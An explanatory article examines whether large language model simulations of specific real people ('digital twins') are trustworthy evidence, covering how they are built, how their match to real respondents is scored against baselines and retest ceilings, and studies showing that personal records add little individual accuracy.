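# Can Language Model Simulations of Specific Real People Be Trusted as Evidence?

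## What is a simulation of a specific person, and what could it be evidence of?

A simulation of a specific person is a large language model set up to answer questions as that real person would. A large language model is a program that learns to predict how a text continues by training on a very large body of text. Someone can give the model an interview or past survey answers and tell it to reply as the person who gave them. The model will then answer even questions that nobody ever asked that person. Many researchers call such a simulation a digital twin.

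The practice has spread from universities to the market. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes a Stanford project that simulated 1,052 American adults. Three members of the team later co-founded Simile, which sells panels of simulated respondents and raised $100 million in February 2026, according to *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026). Users of these panels want the replies to count as evidence about real people, and whether they can depends first on where the replies come from.

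### From an interview to an answer

Suppose Dorothy Kessler, an invented 61-year-old former bus dispatcher in Ohio, answers a question from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. The question is how much confidence she has in the people who run banks, and she can choose "a great deal", "only some" or "hardly any".

Simulating a specific person starts with source material about them. In the Stanford study, Dorothy would have talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer. The interviewer followed a script from the American Voices Project, an academic interview study, which begins by asking for the person's life story. It also came up with about 80 follow-up questions per interview. The average participant spoke about 6,500 words. Other teams use existing material. Kinzinger and Hartmann took up to 766 answers per person from the German Socio-Economic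 Panel, a survey that has followed households since 1984. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) uses people's Facebook posts, and *InterviewSim* (2026) uses more than 11,000 hours of published interviews with 1,000 public figures.

Next the builder has to get this material into the model, and the simpler of the two ways is prompting. The prompt is the text that a model receives and continues, and Dorothy's whole transcript can go into it. Park and colleagues put an instruction before the transcript, telling the model that it is simulating a specific real respondent and must answer as that person would. Up to four questions with their answer options follow the transcript. Nothing inside the model changes, and it can simulate somebody else with the next prompt. The team first used OpenAI's GPT-4o and later repeated the work with Anthropic's Claude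 Opus 5.5. According to *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), in the first version they also had a language model comment on each transcript in the role of a psychologist or an economist, and they added those comments to the prompt.

Small choices at this stage affect the answers. Kinzinger and Hartmann compared a written summary of each person with the raw list of questions and replies. With all the material included, the raw list gave more accurate simulations in all six comparisons, by 0.3 to 9.8 percentage points. A summary has to leave out some details, and which ones depends on the person or model that writes it.

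The second way is fine-tuning, in which the builder trains the model further on many examples, adjusting its weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) until its output is closer to the examples. The examples can come from the person being simulated. *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance* (2026) fine-tuned a small OpenAI model on conversation transcripts, marked for the timing and rhythm of speech, so that it would imitate an individual's way of talking. The examples can also come from other people. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, on some participants' interviews and survey answers, then tested it on participants whose answers were not used in training. Such a model has learned how interviews and survey answers are related across many people, but any information it has about Dorothy in particular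 still comes from the prompt.

The question comes next, and the model continues the text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why the continuation can sound like a person. The first phase of training rewards a model for predicting what comes next in books, news articles and forum discussions. People wrote those texts and appear in them, so predicting them well requires some working model of those people's aims, temperaments and styles. A later phase trains the model to behave as a helpful assistant. A user who gives the model a prompt about Dorothy is asking this assistant to play her.

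The model starts with a range of possible Dorothys rather than a single one. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares the process to improvised theatre, because at each point the model holds a range of characters that fit the text so far, and every word it produces narrows that range. An answer is one draw from the range. For the bank question, the model might give "hardly any" a probability of 60 per cent, "only some" 30 and "a great deal" 10, but the user would see only the answer drawn, such as "hardly any".

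### What went into the answer

Suppose there were three versions of Dorothy's transcript. In the first, she tells the interviewer that she has hardly any faith in the people who run banks. In the second, she doesn't say this, but she mentions that she moved her savings to a credit union in 2009 after a quarrel about fees. In the third, she talks about her children, her route maps and her knees, and never mentions money. The simulation could print "hardly any" in all three cases. In the first case it repeats what she said, and in the second it infers the answer from what she said. In the third it can rely only on the model's generalizations about people, or about 61-year-old women from Ohio.

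Di Cursi and colleagues call this last ingredient the prior, meaning the tendencies that shape an answer whoever the person is. The prior includes both how people usually respond and how the model responds when it has no personal information. A model will fill in a personality questionnaire for someone it has no text about, and the result can look reasonable. Gemma, a small, older open model from Google, missed people's real openness scores by 0.49 points on a five-point scale when it had their Facebook posts, and by 0.47 points when it had no text about them.

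Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 check transcripts of two-hour interviews with 200 participants against 150 survey questions, to measure how much the interviews left to be filled in. Participants had stated their answer to 10.5 per cent of the questions and implied it for another 31 per cent. For the remaining 59 per cent, a simulation would have to rely on faint hints and general assumptions. Participants had stated or implied 70 per cent of the answers about facts of their lives, but only 26 per cent of those about political attitudes and votes. These labels are a model's judgments, so the percentages are estimates, but the gap between facts and opinions is too wide to be explained by labelling errors.

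There is also no sharp line between inference and assumption. One participant had said "I've been on disability for about 17 years", which makes it almost certain that they have no supervisor at work. Another had described their politics as very liberal in almost all situations, and the labelling model counted this as implying a view on the death penalty. That step needs a premise about what liberals generally think, and some liberals are exceptions. The further a question is from anything the person said, the more the answer depends on such premises.

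The output carries no trace of the proportions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, put the difficulty in a formula. They were studying models that play fictional characters, but the reasoning applies equally to real people:

P(a | c, h) ∝ q(a | c, h) × w(a | h)

Here *a* is an answer or action, *c* is the description of the character, and *h* is everything that has happened so far. The first factor, *q*, is how strongly the description favours *a*. The second, *w*, is how readily the model produces *a* regardless of the description. An observer sees only their product. For example, "hardly any" has a probability of 60 per cent if Dorothy's transcript favours the three options in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1 and the model has no leaning of its own, but also if the transcript favours none of them and the model's own leaning is 6 to 3 to 1.

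To separate the factors, one has to run the model again without the character. Zhang and colleagues did this at 3,846 decision points in 40 stories. At about three-quarters of them, the model's behaviour without the character was already consistent with the character's description. Behaviour that looks faithful to a character may therefore owe little to the description. Someone who reads a single reply from Dorothy's simulation cannot make this comparison. Asking the simulation for its reasons is no substitute, because those reasons are also generated text, shaped by the same mix of factors.

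Someone who also has the transcript is better placed. But where the transcript states the answer, it is better evidence than the simulation, which is at most a convenient way to find that answer. The simulation adds only answers that Dorothy did not give, and those rest on inference and assumption.

### One person, a type of person, a sample

Much of the research under the same heading simulates types of people rather than individuals. In a demographic simulation, the prompt gives only a few traits. The version that Park and colleagues used for comparison gave political ideology, party, race, sex and age. Every moderate, independent white woman of 61 gets the same prompt as Dorothy, so the answers cannot reflect whatever sets Dorothy apart from the others, even if the simulation is labelled with her name.

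A silicon sample is a set of simulated respondents that stands in for a human survey sample. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to create one. Researchers can prompt a model with background traits, or they can build each respondent from a real person's interviews and earlier answers. Either way, the aim is usually to learn something about a population, such as an average or the effect of a message, and errors about individuals can cancel out. If a hundred people split evenly between yes and no, a silicon sample that gets every one of them wrong still reports the correct fifty-fifty split. That would be good enough for a pollster but useless to anyone who wants to know what one of those people thinks, so a good record in predicting survey totals is weak evidence that simulations of named people are accurate.

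### Four things it might be evidence of

Even with the right person in view, "what Dorothy's simulation says" could bear on several different facts.

The simulation could most directly be evidence of which of the three options she would pick if an interviewer asked her. Nearly all the testing addresses this target, because researchers can check it by asking her. It is a modest target, since her answer depends on the wording and the options, and she might answer differently next month.

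Dorothy's beliefs are harder to establish than her answers. She may say "only some" out of politeness, or because she has never thought about the matter and the middle option looks safe. A simulation that correctly predicts this reply has predicted her behaviour in a survey. That doesn't show that she has moderate trust in bankers, and neither would her real reply.

Predicting what a person would do, such as whether she would close her last bank account if the fees went up, is different again. People misjudge their own conduct, and an interview records mostly what they say about themselves. The Stanford participants also played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of five dollars to share with another participant. No participant said in the interview how they would play, and the labelling model found grounds to infer it in only 5.5 per cent of cases. Richer source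 material did not make predictions of these choices more accurate.

The last target is an event Dorothy remembers, a 2009 meeting in which a branch manager told her something about a refund. A model can infer some of her opinions from others, since someone who distrusts banks may well distrust insurers. But what the manager said is a single fact, and if she never mentioned it, the model can't infer it from her other answers or from knowledge of people in general. The model can still produce a fluent account of the meeting, which would resemble what psychologists call confabulation, a false statement about the past made without intent to deceive.

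### Testimony and prediction

If the refund ever came to court, Dorothy could testify because she was in the room. She heard what the manager said and has some memory of it, so her testimony depends, however imperfectly, on what happened. In common-law courts, ordinary witnesses generally report what they observed and leave opinions to experts. Witnesses misremember, so a lawyer can ask her who else was present, why she waited so long to complain, or how her story fits the letter she wrote that week. Her answers can reveal facts that nobody in the courtroom knew, and can also show that she is mistaken.

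None of this applies to the simulation. Its words depend on what she told an interviewer years later and on text by many other people. The 2009 meeting affects its answers only if she spoke about it. Cross-examining the simulation produces more text from the same transcript, which adds detail but no new information. If the lawyer ran the same question again, the model might produce a different character who also fits the transcript but remembers a different promise.

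So the simulation's reply is a prediction about a witness. Joon Sung Park, the study's lead researcher, aptly compared it, speaking to Stanford HAI, to a good friend, or perhaps a therapist, predicting how someone would answer. Such predictions can be very accurate, and people rely on them all the time. Some are more dependable than a nervous witness, so it would be a mistake to dismiss them as a lower sort of evidence. But we judge a prediction by how often the predictor has been right about similar questions, rather than by whether they were there to see what happened. For a simulation, this means testing it on questions whose real answers the testers know and have withheld from it.

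A simulation's good record on one target does not show that it is accurate on others. Suppose a simulation predicts Dorothy would say that the manager promised her a refund. Dorothy is honest and has a good memory, so one might conclude that the manager did promise it. Her honesty and memory may be good reason to believe what she says, but the simulation has no basis for predicting what she would say about the refund unless the subject came up in its source material, even if it scores well on questions about banks and churches.

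How good the record must be also depends on the stakes. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), a policy brief by Park and his co-authors, proposes using simulations for "what if" questions, such as how people would react to a new public health message, and lists over-reliance among the risks. A researcher who tries two wordings of such a message on simulated people loses little if they mislead her, since real people will see the message before she draws conclusions. A doctor who asks Dorothy's simulation whether she would want the operation, while Dorothy lies unconscious, may have no later chance to ask Dorothy herself. The question is therefore which of the four targets, and which uses, such predictions are reliable enough for.

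## How is the match between a simulation and its person scored?

Testers withhold some of the person's answers from the simulation, ask it those held-out questions, and score how closely its answers match the person's. They can calculate the score in several ways, and the same answers sometimes get 0.85 on one measure and zero on another.

### Five people, two questions

Suppose Dorothy and four other invented people answer two questions on a scale from 1 to 5: how important savings are to them (question A) and how often they quarrel with their bank (question B).

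| Person | Answer to A | Answer to B | Deviation on A | Deviation on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bea | 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Carlos | 5 | 2 | +1 | 0 |
| Dev | 5 | 3 | +1 | +1 |
| Dorothy | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 2 | | |

A deviation is the person's answer minus the average answer to that question. Suppose a simulation replies 4 to A and 2 to B for everybody. Those are the two averages, so its replies reflect what people in general say but contain nothing specific to any of the five. Dorothy cares much less about savings than Carlos does, but the simulation gives the same reply for both.

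### Hits and near misses

The simplest measure is exact-match accuracy:

accuracy = number of identical answers ÷ number of answers

The constant simulation matches two people on A and three on B, so it scores 50 per cent. Exact matching suits questions whose options have no order, such as religion. On an ordered scale, it ignores how close a reply is. Carlos said 5, but a reply of 4 for him scores no better than a reply of 1.

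The score also depends on how lopsided the answers are. If nine people in ten give the same answer, anyone can score 90 per cent by repeating it. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is calculated from how often the simulations and the people give each answer. A simulation that gives the same answer for everyone on a question therefore gets a kappa of zero on that question. The correction can change how results compare. In tests by Park and colleagues, interview-based simulations matched 80 per cent of answers about facts and behaviour but 66 per cent of people's descriptions of themselves, such as their health and happiness. The kappas were almost equal, at 0.46 and 0.45.

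Range-based accuracy gives credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute deviation ÷ range of the scale)

Here "mean absolute deviation" is the average distance between the simulation's answers and the person's own. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 while the simulation answers 6. The simulation is off by one point out of a possible six, so its accuracy is 0.833. The constant simulation in the table is off by a total of 6 points over ten answers, an average of 0.6 on a scale with a range of 4, so it scores 0.85.

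That score is less impressive than it sounds, because even a bad predictor scores well above zero. A reply of 3 on a five-point scale is never more than two points off, so it always earns at least 0.5. Replies that Peng and colleagues drew at random scored 0.629.

### Dividing by the person's own consistency

People do not always repeat their own answers. Park and colleagues put the same questions to their participants again after two weeks, and the new answers to the General Social Survey matched the old ones 79.5 per cent of the time. This is retest agreement. It seems unfair to blame a simulation for failing to match an answer that the person might not repeat, so many researchers report normalised accuracy:

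normalised accuracy = simulation's accuracy ÷ retest agreement

The division partly allows for inconsistency, but it also raises the scores of predictors that use no information about the person. On the Stanford questions, predicting the sample's most common answer for every participant matched 59.3 per cent of answers, a normalised accuracy of 75 per cent. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reconstructed another team's test and found that predicting the average answer scored 92.6 per cent.

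A fairer scale would run from the common-answer baseline, 59.3 per cent, to retest agreement, 79.5 per cent. The interview-based simulations matched 69.4 per cent of answers, which gives them a normalised accuracy of 87 per cent but puts them only halfway along this scale.

### Correlation across what?

A correlation measures whether two lists rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, and for lists *x* and *y* with averages x̄ and ȳ it is

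r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The score depends on which answers go into the lists. If all ten answers from the table go in together, the constant simulation scores 10 ÷ √(10 × 18), or about 0.75, entirely because it gives higher answers to A than to B, as people do.

Computing the correlation separately for each person, across questions, doesn't remove the problem, because a simulation can still score higher by predicting which questions draw high answers from everybody. Park and colleagues used this measure for the economic games, and they acknowledge in their supplement that it "largely rewards knowing which games elicit larger amounts". Demographic simulations scored 0.56 on it and interview-based ones 0.48. The team also measured how well the simulations predicted which participants gave or contributed more within each game, which does test whether they can tell people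 apart. The order then reversed and both scores were low, at 0.04 for demographic simulations and 0.11 for interview-based ones.

Peng and colleagues therefore compute the correlation across people, one question at a time. Knowing the average answer can't raise this correlation. A simulation that gives everyone the same answer has no variation to correlate, so the team enters a zero. Even prompts with no personal information averaged 0.08 in their study, because participants had seen different versions of some questions and the replies varied with the version.

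This measure, in turn, does not capture whether the replies are too high or too low. Peng and colleagues imagine two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7, and whose simulations answer 3 and 5. The simulations rank the two people correctly, but each answer is one point too high.

### The share of the differences explained

Ahn and colleagues compare the deviations directly. They first convert every scale to run from 0 to 100, so that five-point and seven-point questions count equally. They then subtract the average human answer to each question from each person's answer and each simulation's reply. Finally, they correlate the two sets of deviations across all people and questions and square the result. The square is the share of the variance in people's deviations that a straight-line formula could predict from the simulations' deviations. Variance is the average squared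 distance from the mean. The constant simulation's deviations are all zero, so it explains none of the variance.

A contrasting simulation shows what raises the score on each measure. Suppose it answers question A with 3, 3, 4, 4 and 1, one point too low for each person, and question B with 3, 2, 3, 4 and 3, one point too high for each person.

| Measure | 4 and 2 for everybody | Right order, always one point off |
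|---|---|---|
| Exact-match accuracy | 50% | 0% |
| Range-based accuracy | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Correlation over all ten answers | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Correlation across people, within each question | none | 1.00 |
| Share of variance in deviations explained | 0% | 44% |

The simulation with no information about the individuals does better on the first three measures. The last figure is only 44 per cent because errors about the average remain in the remainders. If the testers subtracted the simulation's own averages from its replies, it would be 100 per cent. Even then, the measure would not reflect the size of the deviations. Deviations half as large as the real ones would also score 100 per cent, so the testers also need a measure of error.

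Reshuffling is a cruder check, in which the testers reassign each person's predictions to someone else and score them again. In the example, the constant simulation still gets 0.85. Any part of a score that remains after the swap does not depend on matching the right simulation with the right person.

A researcher who only wants a population average doesn't need a simulation to predict how individuals deviate from it. But some studies need those predictions even though they aren't about any particular person. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) considers experiments in which simulations would replace some of the human measurement. Reproducing the average difference between two groups is not enough for this purpose. The simulation has to predict who responds more or less strongly than others in the same group.

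### What a score has to beat

A score means little without the scores of simpler predictors on the same questions. Random answers are the lowest baseline, and they matched 35 per cent of answers on the 150 questions that Park and colleagues scored.

The common-answer baseline is much harder to beat. It must exclude the person's own answer, so Ahn and colleagues split participants into five groups and predict each group's answers from the average of the other four. They also looked at 52 empirical papers that use simulated respondents. Six compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, and none of the six reported this baseline.

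One objection to the baseline is that it has an unfair advantage, since it requires other people's answers to the same question. Ahn and colleagues mention a team led by Mumin Jia that left it out for this reason. The objection is strong if the aim is to choose a tool for a new question, where no such answers exist. It is much weaker if the aim is to find out whether a score reflects knowledge of Dorothy, because that requires comparison with a predictor that has no information about her. For older questions, a public survey can often supply the answers the baseline needs. The most common answers in the 2022 General Social Survey matched 56.3 per cent of the Stanford participants' answers on 132 shared questions, compared with 57.2 per cent for the sample's own most common answers.

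Another baseline is the same model with no personal information, which shows how well its prior predicts answers alone. A simulation based on the person's demographics is a stricter baseline, since a simulation that can't beat it is only predicting a type of person. In the Stanford study, demographic simulations matched 60.4 per cent of answers, barely more than predicting the most common answer did.

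The last comparison is with a conventional statistical model. Park and colleagues trained gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up many small sets of yes-or-no rules, to predict each participant's answers from their other survey answers and demographic traits. These models scored 72.6 per cent. They too were trained on other people's answers to the target question, about 840 per question. When trained on only 25 people, they scored 57.6 per cent, and with 200 they scored 69.8 per cent. The comparison therefore also indicates how many real respondents a conventional model would need to do as well as a simulation. Ahn and colleagues use ridge regression, a weighted sum of survey answers that keeps the weights small, for the same purpose.

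Some measures include a baseline. Park and colleagues asked simulations of 200 participants to give each answer option a probability, and computed a Brier score, the average squared gap between those probabilities and what the person chose. The Brier skill score is 1 minus the ratio of that score to the score of a forecaster who predicts the sample's percentages for everyone. A skill score of zero means no improvement on those percentages, and demographic simulations scored 0.03.

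### Signal, noise and the ceiling

Even a perfect simulation would miss some answers. To see how many, one can divide an answer into parts:

answer = question average + deviation

deviation = stable signal + noise

The stable signal is the part of a deviation that recurs when the person answers again, and noise is the rest. Dorothy answered 2 on savings, where the average is 4, so her deviation is −2. She may never have cared about savings, or she may have misread the scale and would answer 4 tomorrow. A single answer isn't enough to tell how much of the deviation is stable signal and how much is noise.

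More data of the same kind doesn't help. Every additional person supplies another deviation with two unknown parts. Asking Dorothy about insurance doesn't settle it either, since she may really care about insurance and not about savings. But if the same people answer the same question twice, the signal is in both answers while the noise is new each time. Call the two deviations d₁ = s + n₁ and d₂ = s + n₂. If the noise on one day is unrelated to the signal and to the noise on the other day, whatever the two sets of deviations have in common is signal, and their correlation is

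r = variance of s ÷ (variance of s + variance of noise)

This is the stable share of the variance in deviations. Ahn and colleagues estimated it from about 2,000 Americans who answered 49 questions twice, typically four weeks apart. The correlation between the two rounds was 0.612, so about 61 per cent of the variance was stable and the rest was noise.

A simulation that captured every person's stable signal exactly would therefore explain only 61 per cent of the variance in their deviations, because no interview can reveal that Dorothy will misread a scale next month. The ceiling on the correlation is the square root of the stable share, here 0.78. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the general rule for psychological tests, by which a test with a retest correlation of 0.40 cannot correlate above about 0.63 with anything else. In a small sample, a score can still exceed its ceiling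 by chance, as *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) points out about comparisons between models and human raters.

The ceiling of 0.78 is higher than the 0.612 that people achieved with their own earlier answers, because those earlier answers are also noisy. A simulation could therefore exceed the retest benchmark in principle, which would give it a normalised accuracy above 100 per cent.

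Some researchers use the retest to estimate what a correlation would be without noise. Spearman's correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two sides' reliabilities. Each side's reliability is the correlation between its answers and its answers when asked again. On ordered survey questions, Park and colleagues' best prompted simulations correlated 0.64 with participants. The participants' reliability was 0.76 and the simulations' was nearly 1, so the corrected correlation is 0.74. The corrected figure is useful for judging the method, but predictions of Dorothy's actual reply are only as accurate as the uncorrected figure indicates.

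All of these estimates depend on the gap between the two sessions. If it is short, people may repeat answers they remember, so random error in their first answers is counted as stable opinion. Over a longer gap, some people will change their minds, and those real changes are counted as error. Park and colleagues compared their two-week retest with reliability estimates from the General Social Survey's panels, which reinterviewed people every two years. For 131 shared questions, the two-week correlations averaged 0.81 and the panel estimates 0.73, which suggests that memory made the two-week answers somewhat more consistent. A person's mood can also affect both an interview and a survey taken the same day, so a simulation based on the interview can predict part of what a later retest would count as error. Scoring against the second session guards against this, and when Park and colleagues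 did so, the ranking of their types of simulation stayed the same.

Within stable signal, Ahn and colleagues separate a person's general tendency to answer high or low from their reactions to particular questions, such as liking jazz but not cilantro. Dev is one point above average on both questions, which may reflect a habit of choosing high numbers. Dorothy is far below average on savings and exactly average on quarrels. A simulation could reproduce Dorothy's general tendency and still be poor at predicting what she thinks of anything in particular. If she picks the middle option out of politeness every time, that also counts as stable signal.

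## How much of the accuracy comes from knowing the person?

The most direct test compares a simulation of a person with the same model given no information about that person. A team based mainly at Columbia Business School did this across 19 studies and found that the model was almost as accurate without the personal information.

### Taking the record away

The source material came from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions. The four survey waves took the average person about two and a half hours in total. More than half of the questions came from personality tests, and the rest covered demographics, reasoning, economic preferences, purchases at stated prices and classic experiments on judgment. On questions withheld from the simulations, accuracy was about 72 per cent, or 88 per cent of the participants'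 retest agreement, which looks much like the Stanford result.

Those questions came from established research, however, and the model's training data may have included the typical answers. Peng and colleagues therefore brought back 1,784 members of the panel between April and June 2025 for 19 further studies, many of them unpublished or newly designed. The team registered its plans and 164 outcomes in advance. The outcomes included how willing someone was to share a particular article and how likely they were to apply for a particular job. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions for each participant, given varying amounts of information about that person.

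| Information about the person | Range-based accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |

The model scored only 1.4 percentage points lower with no personal information than with the person's full record. Adding demographic traits raised the score by 1.2 points, and adding hundreds of the person's other answers raised it by another 0.2, a difference small enough to be chance.

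The benefit is clearer in the correlations. With the full record, they were positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, so the simulations contained some information about which people would give higher answers than others. On one outcome, how little control people felt they had, the record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. That outcome was exceptional, though. The average correlation was 0.197, which corresponds to about 4 per cent of the variance in people's answers.

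A poor set-up does not seem to be the reason. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the panel's earlier answers. The original GPT-4.1 with its randomness set to zero still gave the best results, with a correlation of 0.232. A summary a tenth as long as the full record worked about as well.

### Five distortions

In the version published in *Science Advances* in 2026, Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the simulations differed from the people. They call the first insufficient individuation, meaning that the answers stay too close to what the model would say about anyone. The simulations' answers varied less than the participants' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers based on the full record differed by an average of 0.175 from those the model gave without personal information, and by 0.252 from the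 participants' own.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the simulations, because human answers contain noise. When the panel answered a different set of questions twice, their second answers differed from their first by about 0.183. So if Dorothy answered again, her new answer could be further from her original one than her simulation's answer is from the generic model's. Some of the 0.252, though probably not all, is noise that no simulation could avoid.

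Stereotyping is the second distortion. The full-record answers were only 0.132 away from those based on demographics alone, which suggests that Dorothy's simulation would answer largely as it would for any other woman of her age, income and politics. But here too, two simulations that share a model will resemble each other whether or not they stereotype anybody. A better test, which the Stanford team later ran, is to take the cases where the two simulations disagree and check which one matches the person.

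Simulations were also less accurate, on average, for people with less education, people with lower incomes, and people whose political views or religious attendance lay towards the extremes. Peng and colleagues call this representation bias. The team had no repeat answers to the new questions, so it could not check whether the people it simulated badly were also less consistent in their own answers.

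The fourth distortion is a consistent lean in the simulations' opinions. They were more likely than the participants to believe that people are fair and can be trusted. They were also more accepting of algorithms in hiring and less bothered by targeted advertising. They rated ideas as less creative if the ideas came from humans, so the lean is not simply a preference for people or for machines.

Finally, the simulations were too rational and too knowledgeable. On questions with correct answers, such as those about fees and surcharges, they tended to answer perfectly where the participants did not. They also missed some common human habits in less famous experiments. For example, people tend to stay with whatever option is already selected for them, and the simulations showed this default effect strongly in a well-known published experiment but not in a new one. Peng and colleagues think the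 model had probably learned the published result in training. If so, success on the famous version is weak evidence that a simulation would predict Dorothy's behaviour in a situation nobody has written about.

### What the simulations miss

The correlation of about 0.2 could be low just because people's own answers are noisy. Ahn and colleagues tested this by analysing the predictions from the Columbia studies together with three other sets of predictions. One came from *Twin-2K-500*. Another used GPT-3 to predict attitudes in the American National Election Studies, a long-running political survey. The last, SocSci210, covers 210 social science experiments, and its predictions came from a model fine-tuned on 170 of them and tested on the other 40.

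| Predictions | Simulation's accuracy | Accuracy of predicting the average answer | Variance in deviations explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Columbia studies | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| Election survey, 2016 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210, held-out studies | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

In every row, giving each person the average answer of the other participants was more accurate than using the simulation.

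The few per cent in the last column are a small share, but they do reflect the individuals being simulated. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned the predictions from the Columbia studies to the wrong participants 10,000 times, the share explained never rose above 0.036 per cent.

Noise explains only part of the shortfall. In Twin-2K-500, the only one of the four datasets with repeated answers, about 61 per cent of the variance in deviations is estimated to be stable. The simulations explained 5.3 per cent of the variance, less than a tenth of the stable part. General tendencies to answer high or low made up 6.4 percentage points of the stable part, and the simulations recovered about a third of that. Reactions to particular questions made up the other 54.8 points, and the simulations recovered only a tenth of that. People's own answers from about four weeks earlier recovered 58 per cent of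 these reactions, so most of them are lasting features of the person.

How well the simulations captured people's reactions to specific questions varied greatly from question to question. On ten questions about support for policies, the reactions they captured accounted for 13.4 per cent of the variance in deviations. On 29 questions outside that task, the figure was 0.4 per cent, although people's reactions to those questions were almost as stable. Both sets of questions involved the same people, model and records.

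Ahn and colleagues then looked for ways to improve the predictions. In the Columbia studies, the share of variance explained rose from 0.1 per cent with no personal information to 2.2 per cent with demographics, then doubled to 4.4 per cent with the full record, which is still very low. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, reached 2.2 to 3.4 per cent with the full record. In Twin-2K-500, the best of the alternative models and prompts reached 6.2 per cent.

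In the Columbia studies, fine-tuning made the simulations differ from one another about as much as people do, but those differences matched the differences between the real people less closely. The spread of the simulations' answers rose from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread, while the question-specific variance they captured fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points. In Twin-2K-500, fine-tuning lowered the captured variance from 5.7 to 0.5 points.

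Park and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning, which raised their open model's exact matches on the General Social Survey from 69.0 to 75.2 per cent. But the training data included other participants' answers to the target questions, so gains of this kind may not carry over to new questions. One of the SocSci210 models explained 7.6 per cent of the variance in deviations in the studies it was trained on, but only 0.7 per cent in new studies. The lower figure is more relevant to anyone who wants to ask Dorothy's simulation a new question.

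### Information left in the records

A simulation can miss a stable opinion because the source material contains no clue to it, or because the model fails to use the clue. To separate these possibilities, Ahn and colleagues used the same records in a ridge regression, the weighted sum of survey answers described earlier. The regression explained 9.0 per cent of the variance in deviations in the Columbia studies and 15.4 per cent in Twin-2K-500, while the simulations explained 4.4 and 5.3 per cent.

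So the records contained at least two to three times as much usable information as the language model extracted. The regression had an advantage, because it trained on other participants' answers to each target question. If people who dislike haggling also tend to dislike subscription fees, for example, the regression can learn this link from the data, whereas the language model has to know or guess it. The comparison therefore doesn't show that any model could have extracted the extra information without other participants' answers.

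Peng and colleagues ran a similar comparison with boosted decision trees, and their results suggest that the records contain limited information about the new questions. Even after training on 650 people's answers to a question, the trees predicted the remaining participants' answers with an average correlation below 0.29, which is about 8 per cent of the variance. The simulations matched the correlation of trees trained on about 180 people, which is impressive because they need no answers to the new question. Still, two quite different statistical methods, both with extra data, explained only 8 or 9 per cent of the variance on these new questions. Another method might do better, but hundreds of answers about personality and reasoning may contain few clues to whether someone would share a particular news article.

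A small experiment shows that the form in which a model receives a person's record can matter, as well as the content. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) used 40 Twin-2K-500 questions about whether people would buy a product at a stated price. Its system analyzed 20 people's decisions on 20 products and selected two relevant tendencies, restraint in spending and a taste for uncommon brands. It then replaced each person's full record with seven relevant answers and a set of rules for applying them.

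The team tested this on 30 other people and 20 other products, using a small OpenAI model. Accuracy rose from 57.3 to 62.3 per cent against the answers from one survey wave, and from 55.8 to 62.6 per cent against those from the next. Three other models that read the full record, including a larger version of the same model, did not reliably improve on the original scores. The shorter material contained no new facts about anyone, so the small model had evidently made poor use of the full record. But some of the gain may have come from the rules, which the system had chosen using real purchase decisions and which may describe shoppers in general. The questions were yes-or-no, so random guessing would score 50 per cent, and people repeated their own answers 85 per cent of the time.

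### Two European panels

All the evidence discussed so far comes from American participants, much of it from a single panel. Two 2026 studies used long-running European surveys and reached different results.

Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used the LISS panel, which has surveyed the same Dutch households repeatedly. They built simulations from 34 background facts and the answers people had given before 2023, then tested them on later answers. In one of two tasks, the models predicted 500 people's answers to the panel's regular questionnaires. GPT-5.4 matched 47.8 per cent of answers with no personal information, 50.7 per cent with the background facts, and 53.1 per cent when it was also given a profile of the person and the past answers closest in meaning to each question. The best of the three models tested,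 Gemini 3 Flash, reached 53.6 per cent.

Including the personal history improved accuracy by only a few points. Simulations did best on questions that most people answer alike and on people with common patterns of answers, where knowledge of the individual matters least. The team also sorted the participants into groups with similar answers and did the same with the simulations. In most cases the two groupings matched no better than chance.

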